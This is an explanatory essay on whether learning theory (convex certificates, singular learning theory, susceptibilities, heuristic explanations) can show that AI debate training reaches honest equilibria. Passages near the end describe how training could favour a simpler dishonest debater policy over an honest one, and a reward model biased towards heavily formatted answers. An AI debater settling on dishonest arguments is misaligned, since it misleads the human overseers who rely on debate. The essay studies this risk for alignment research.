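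Researchers can often tell whether training has reached a local equilibrium by measuring the gradient and the curvature. A safety case must also show that no distant policy would earn much more reward. Learning theory could help in three ways. A convergence proof would guarantee, before training starts, that a run will reach the intended equilibrium. A certificate would put an upper bound on how far a finished run falls short of the best possible result. A forecast would predict which of several solutions training is likely to reach.

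### What a convergence proof would have to assume

The choice of learning rate can't provide the guarantee by itself. In the tilted two-valley example, a run that starts at 0.5 with a small learning rate ends in the worse valley. A large learning rate may be no better, because gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature there. That limit is about 0.28 in the worse valley but 0.23 in the better one, which is more sharply curved. With a learning rate of 0.25, a run can therefore settle in the worse valley but not in the better one.

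In the game with payoff xy, players taking simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards at any learning rate, and a leader can settle at the wrong point even when the follower learns fast. So the theorem UK AISI asks for would need assumptions about much more than the learning rate.

Such a theorem also can't cover every task. If it guaranteed that gradient training quickly reaches near-best play in any game the network is able to play well, it would be false for training with large batches. One such game rewards a debater for computing the parity of an unknown set of bits, and Kearns's bound shows that learning from averages takes exponentially long for some of those sets. Even a local equilibrium is hard to find in the worst case, so a true theorem has to exclude some games as well as some tasks.

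For debate, the theorem would probably need assumptions about the network, the game and the data. For example, it might assume that the network can represent near-best policies and that its gradient vanishes only near them. It might also assume that the prover's loss has no bad local minima once the estimator has replied, and that the training questions reward partial progress, so that the debaters can learn hard skills in stages.

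The assumption about data may be the hardest to check, because a developer would need to know something about what good arguments look like on questions beyond human ability. An asymptotic proof would help developers choose between protocols, but they couldn't use it to argue that a particular run had trained for long enough.

### Certificates from convex optimisation

A certificate applies to a finished network, so it would not require any prediction about training. The best examples come from work that Pilanci and Ergen began in 2020. They showed that training a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay is equivalent to solving a convex problem if the network is wide enough. It is always wide enough if it has one more neuron than there are training examples.

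The method lists in advance every possible activation pattern, meaning the set of training examples that switch a neuron on. Once the pattern is fixed, the neuron's output on those examples is linear in its weights, so the ReLU's nonlinearity is no longer an obstacle. The convex problem gives each pattern its own weights, requires those weights to produce that pattern, and penalises their size so that most patterns go unused.

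Every convex problem of this kind has a companion, its dual, which supplies lower limits on the loss. A tiny case shows how. Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and target 1, and let f be the network's output. The loss is

(1 − f)²/2 + 0.05 × (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights start at zero, the gradient is zero, so training never changes them and the loss stays at 0.5. For a network of any width, the error term is at least 0.1(1 − f) − 0.005 and the weight penalty is at least 0.1f, so the loss is at least 0.095. The stuck run's loss is therefore at most 0.405 above the best possible loss. A single neuron with both weights near 0.95 has a loss of exactly 0.095.

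Safety cases lack this kind of evidence. It puts an upper bound on the missed improvement without anyone having to find the better network, however the run got stuck.

The number of patterns can make the convex problem too large to solve in full. A thousand examples allow up to 2,000 patterns with two inputs each, but about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. Researchers can instead solve the problem with a random sample of patterns, but then the lower limit covers only networks whose neurons use the sampled patterns. Later work has extended the approach to some deeper, convolutional and attention-based networks, usually in simplified form.

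The convex problem also needs a fixed dataset, which debate doesn't provide. And a certificate for the prover against the current estimator wouldn't cover how the estimator would respond to a different prover.

### How singular learning theory compares solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, might provide forecasts. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every setting of the weights a probability instead of picking one. That probability is proportional to a starting probability, called the prior, times e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

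A region of weights can have a high total probability because its loss is low or because it contains many good settings. The theory measures the second factor with the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε gets smaller, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic correction. A small λ means that many nearby settings are almost equally good.

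*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with the loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the good settings form a strip. The strip's width shrinks in proportion to √ε, which makes λ equal to ½. If the data determined both weights in the ordinary way, λ would be 1. In general, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to λ, each direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and each direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

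After n examples, most of a region's probability comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of its minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the region's probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F = nL + λ log n

Bayesian learning favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.31 and a λ of 20, while a complex one has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 60. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 3,284 and 3,553, so Bayesian learning favours the simple solution despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples, they are about 31,230 and 30,691, so it favours the complex one. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 40/0.01.

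Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) warn in *You Are What You Eat* that, because of this trade-off, learning may settle on a simplified version of the intended behaviour when data is limited, even if the training data single out the intended behaviour as the best solution. A run could then miss the intended solution because too few weight settings implement it, whether or not a barrier blocks the path to it.

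### Measuring the local learning coefficient

To estimate λ, researchers draw samples of weights around a finished model. They usually take noisy gradient steps, with an added pull back towards the model so that the samples stay nearby. If L* is the model's own loss, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − L*)

If n/log n is 10,000 and the sampled weights have an average loss 0.002 above the model's, the estimate is 20. Sampling is practical even for fairly large models. The experiments in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the theory to how far a model can be compressed, used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

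It is unclear, though, what the estimates mean at that scale. Ji and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 1 billion weights at all 154 saved checkpoints. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained solution. When they strengthened the pull enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the pull.

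They therefore restricted the samples to a region where predictions hardly changed and calculated most of the estimate from the loss's curvature. Some directions were steeply curved and others nearly flat, with no gap between the two groups. The estimate kept growing as they counted flatter directions, so there was no single value to use in the free-energy formula.

A more basic limit is that λ can be the same at a good minimum and a bad one. In the two-valley example, λ is ½ in both valleys because each is an ordinary minimum of a loss with one weight, so measuring it at the end of a run can't show that the run is in the worse valley. To compare two solutions, a researcher needs the loss and λ of both, but in debate nobody has the honest policy to measure.

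### Susceptibilities

The same samples can show how training data affect a model. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which measure how much a model property would change if training gave slightly more weight to particular data. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

The calculation doesn't require any retraining. For each sampled setting of the weights, researchers record the loss on one training example and the property they care about, such as the loss on a benchmark. The susceptibility is

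χ = −Cov(property, loss on the example − average training loss)

where Cov is the covariance across the samples. If the samples that do unusually well on the example also tend to do unusually well on the benchmark, χ is negative, and giving the example more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used this to correct a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences, and this one favoured long, heavily formatted answers. They calculated susceptibilities for the training examples, used them to reweight the data, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, when the worse answer had the fancier style. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer did, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

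This shows that local measurements can help steer training towards a different solution. But reweighting the data also changed the loss, so the experiment gives no evidence that the first run had failed to reach the best solution to its original problem. The method also needed a benchmark with known answers. UK AISI asks whether susceptibilities could be used to find what change in the training data would produce a target change in behaviour. For a debater stuck at a poor equilibrium, that might help identify which questions to add, if some nearby samples already lean towards honest play.

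### Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to gradient descent?

The main objection to these forecasts is that nobody trains large models by Bayesian learning, and gradient descent can give a very different result. In the two-valley example, the losses in the valleys differ by 0.60, so with 100 examples the posterior favours the better valley by a factor of about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶. Gradient descent from a start of 0.5 still ends in the worse valley every time. Unlike the posterior, its result depends on whether it can reach the better valley from its starting point.

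The people who developed these methods acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior (Pepin Lehalleur et al.). *Patterning* (2026) describes choosing between two learned algorithms for balancing parentheses by targeting their learning coefficients, and notes that its reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours.

One reply is that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling if it runs long enough. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), SGD with small steps and small batches behaves like a noisy process whose long-run distribution is a form of the posterior, and the learning rate and batch size set the noise level. The argument assumes that the noise changes only slowly across weight space and that the run lasts long enough for its starting point to stop affecting the result.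 That can take exponentially long when a high barrier separates two valleys, so the argument is weakest in the case that matters for a bad local minimum.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models SGD as a fluid seeping through a porous material and reaches a more modest conclusion: SGD's local long-run distribution is a version of the posterior, adjusted for which weights SGD can easily reach. This seems closer to real training, but a forecast for a debater would require knowing which regions the training run can reach, which is much of the original question.

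*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) offers a mechanism by which noise could favour simpler solutions without a full Bayesian calculation. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero along both axes, but λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis. Larsson's analysis suggests that a noisy run starting on the x-axis will wander along it until it reaches the y-axis and then stay there, because more nearby settings have a low loss.

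The analysis assumes equally strong noise in every direction and a smooth (analytic) loss, which excludes ReLU networks. Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting behaviour and leaves open whether training converges to it. The argument covers only movement within a connected set of equally good solutions, not whether a run could cross a region of higher loss to reach a better solution.

Experiments give the Bayesian picture some support. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe one in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on a regression task with two competing solutions. The runs first approached the solution with the lower estimated λ, which generalised to new tasks, and later converged to the one with the higher λ, which memorised the training tasks. Bayesian learning would follow the same order as data accumulate. However, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory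 to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports only mixed evidence that differences in free energy predict how long a network takes to switch between solutions. The theory may therefore predict the order of the stages better than their timing, which a company would need to know to decide when to stop training.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

Debaters learn from rewards, but until recently singular learning theory covered only learning from examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to learning from rewards by replacing the loss with the regret G, how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. The free energy becomes nG + λ log n, where n is now the number of complete episodes.

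An experiment tested the prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. A network controlled a mouse that had to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, and the cheese appeared most often in the top-left corner. In runs that passed through every stage, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs with the same settings, the average estimate of the complexity measure λ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell.

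The regret was exact because the game has only 14,520 possible states. The result fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence for the Bayesian explanation. A policy that responds to the cheese's position must constrain the network more than one that ignores it, so λ might rise this way under almost any theory of training.

Elliott and colleagues propose that when a training run ends with a suboptimal policy, that policy may be the right choice for a Bayesian learner with that much data, because its simplicity outweighs the better policy's advantage. The usual explanation is that the optimiser failed or needed more compute. For alignment, they argue that if a theorem guarantees safety only near the optimum, training may select an unsafe policy that is simple enough.

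The tight tolerances in the debate theorem make this a serious concern. Suppose the honest policy earned 0.00008 more than a dishonest one, the largest gap the theorem allowed in the earlier example, and the honest policy's λ was 200 higher, as in the last transition on the grid. The posterior would favour the dishonest policy until training had covered about 44 million debates.

That number is only an illustration, partly because it depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would reduce it to under 4 million without changing which policy is better. The theorem also requires that no possible episode has a higher return than the best policy's average return from the same start. Rewards in prover-estimator debate depend on random draws, so a lucky debate could easily break this condition. The theory assumes a single learner with a fixed regret function, whereas each debater's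 regret function changes as its opponent learns. Elliott and colleagues also leave open how their posterior relates to the path that SGD takes.

### Heuristic explanations

Another approach, proposed by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is to estimate how a network behaves by reasoning about its weights instead of running it on many samples. In a heuristic explanation, researchers would treat parts of the calculation as independent until they found a reason why they are connected, and would then revise the estimate.

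Suppose a debater makes a certain argument only when two internal features are active at once, and each is active in one debate in 100,000. A heuristic explanation that assumes the features are independent would estimate that the argument appears in one debate in ten billion. At that rate, a million sampled debates would almost certainly not contain it. If the weights showed that both features respond to the same cue, the estimate might rise to nearly one in 100,000.

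If the method worked, it could help exploration by finding rare strategies whose rewards training had never sampled. But it would provide estimates, not proofs, and a missing connection could make an estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. It would also describe only the policy the network already has. To exclude a bad local equilibrium, researchers would need to reason about every other policy that different weights could produce, which is a much larger problem.

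### Resolution's programme and the sceptical case

Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. One founder, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, any of which could fail, and to automate much of the work with AI. It wants to draw on heuristic arguments, among other areas, though it describes such agendas as framed around long-term goals.

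Resolution hopes to combine learning theory with game theory on several topics, including "reachable equilibria". Its founders write that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. They aim to prove asymptotic guarantees under assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't aim to prove that neural networks will reach such equilibria, so the step from a local to a global equilibrium would remain an assumption in the theorem, and experiments would have to support that assumption.

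A sceptic could argue that the assumptions will always be too far from practice for this to work. UK AISI itself describes a significant gap between typical training and theoretical models of it, and lists basic questions that theory hasn't answered, including what the noise in SGD contributes and why some learning-rate schedules work better than others. The outcome of training is hard to predict even in very small cases. When networks learn the multiplication table of a finite group, different random seeds lead to different versions of the algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists predicting how often each version appears as an open problem, even for a network with one hidden layer.

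Irving answered this kind of criticism on the 80,000 Hours podcast with an analogy from physics. Engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend without modelling its atoms, he said, and a theory of alignment might likewise be able to ignore the details of a model's architecture. Some experimental evidence suggests otherwise. The reward ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured depended on the arithmetic precision of one layer, a detail a coarse theory would probably leave out.

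Irving also said that AI companies do hardly any theory because they have learned from decades of experience that experiments work. He doubts that this will hold for systems more capable than people, since none of the existing data come from such systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a similar argument from the history of steam engines, which engineers first built by trial and error but needed thermodynamics to make safe at higher pressures and temperatures. The comparison is a good reason to want a theory of training, but it doesn't show that one will be ready in time.

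In the same interview, Irving proposed an experiment that could bring theory and practice closer. Researchers would train a small model many times and save perhaps a thousand checkpoints to map the points where training can branch towards good or bad outcomes. They could then test whether a theory predicts where the branches are and which changes to the algorithm steer a run towards the good outcome. Irving doesn't expect such a map to give full confidence about superintelligent systems, but it could show developers when in training to spend more effort.
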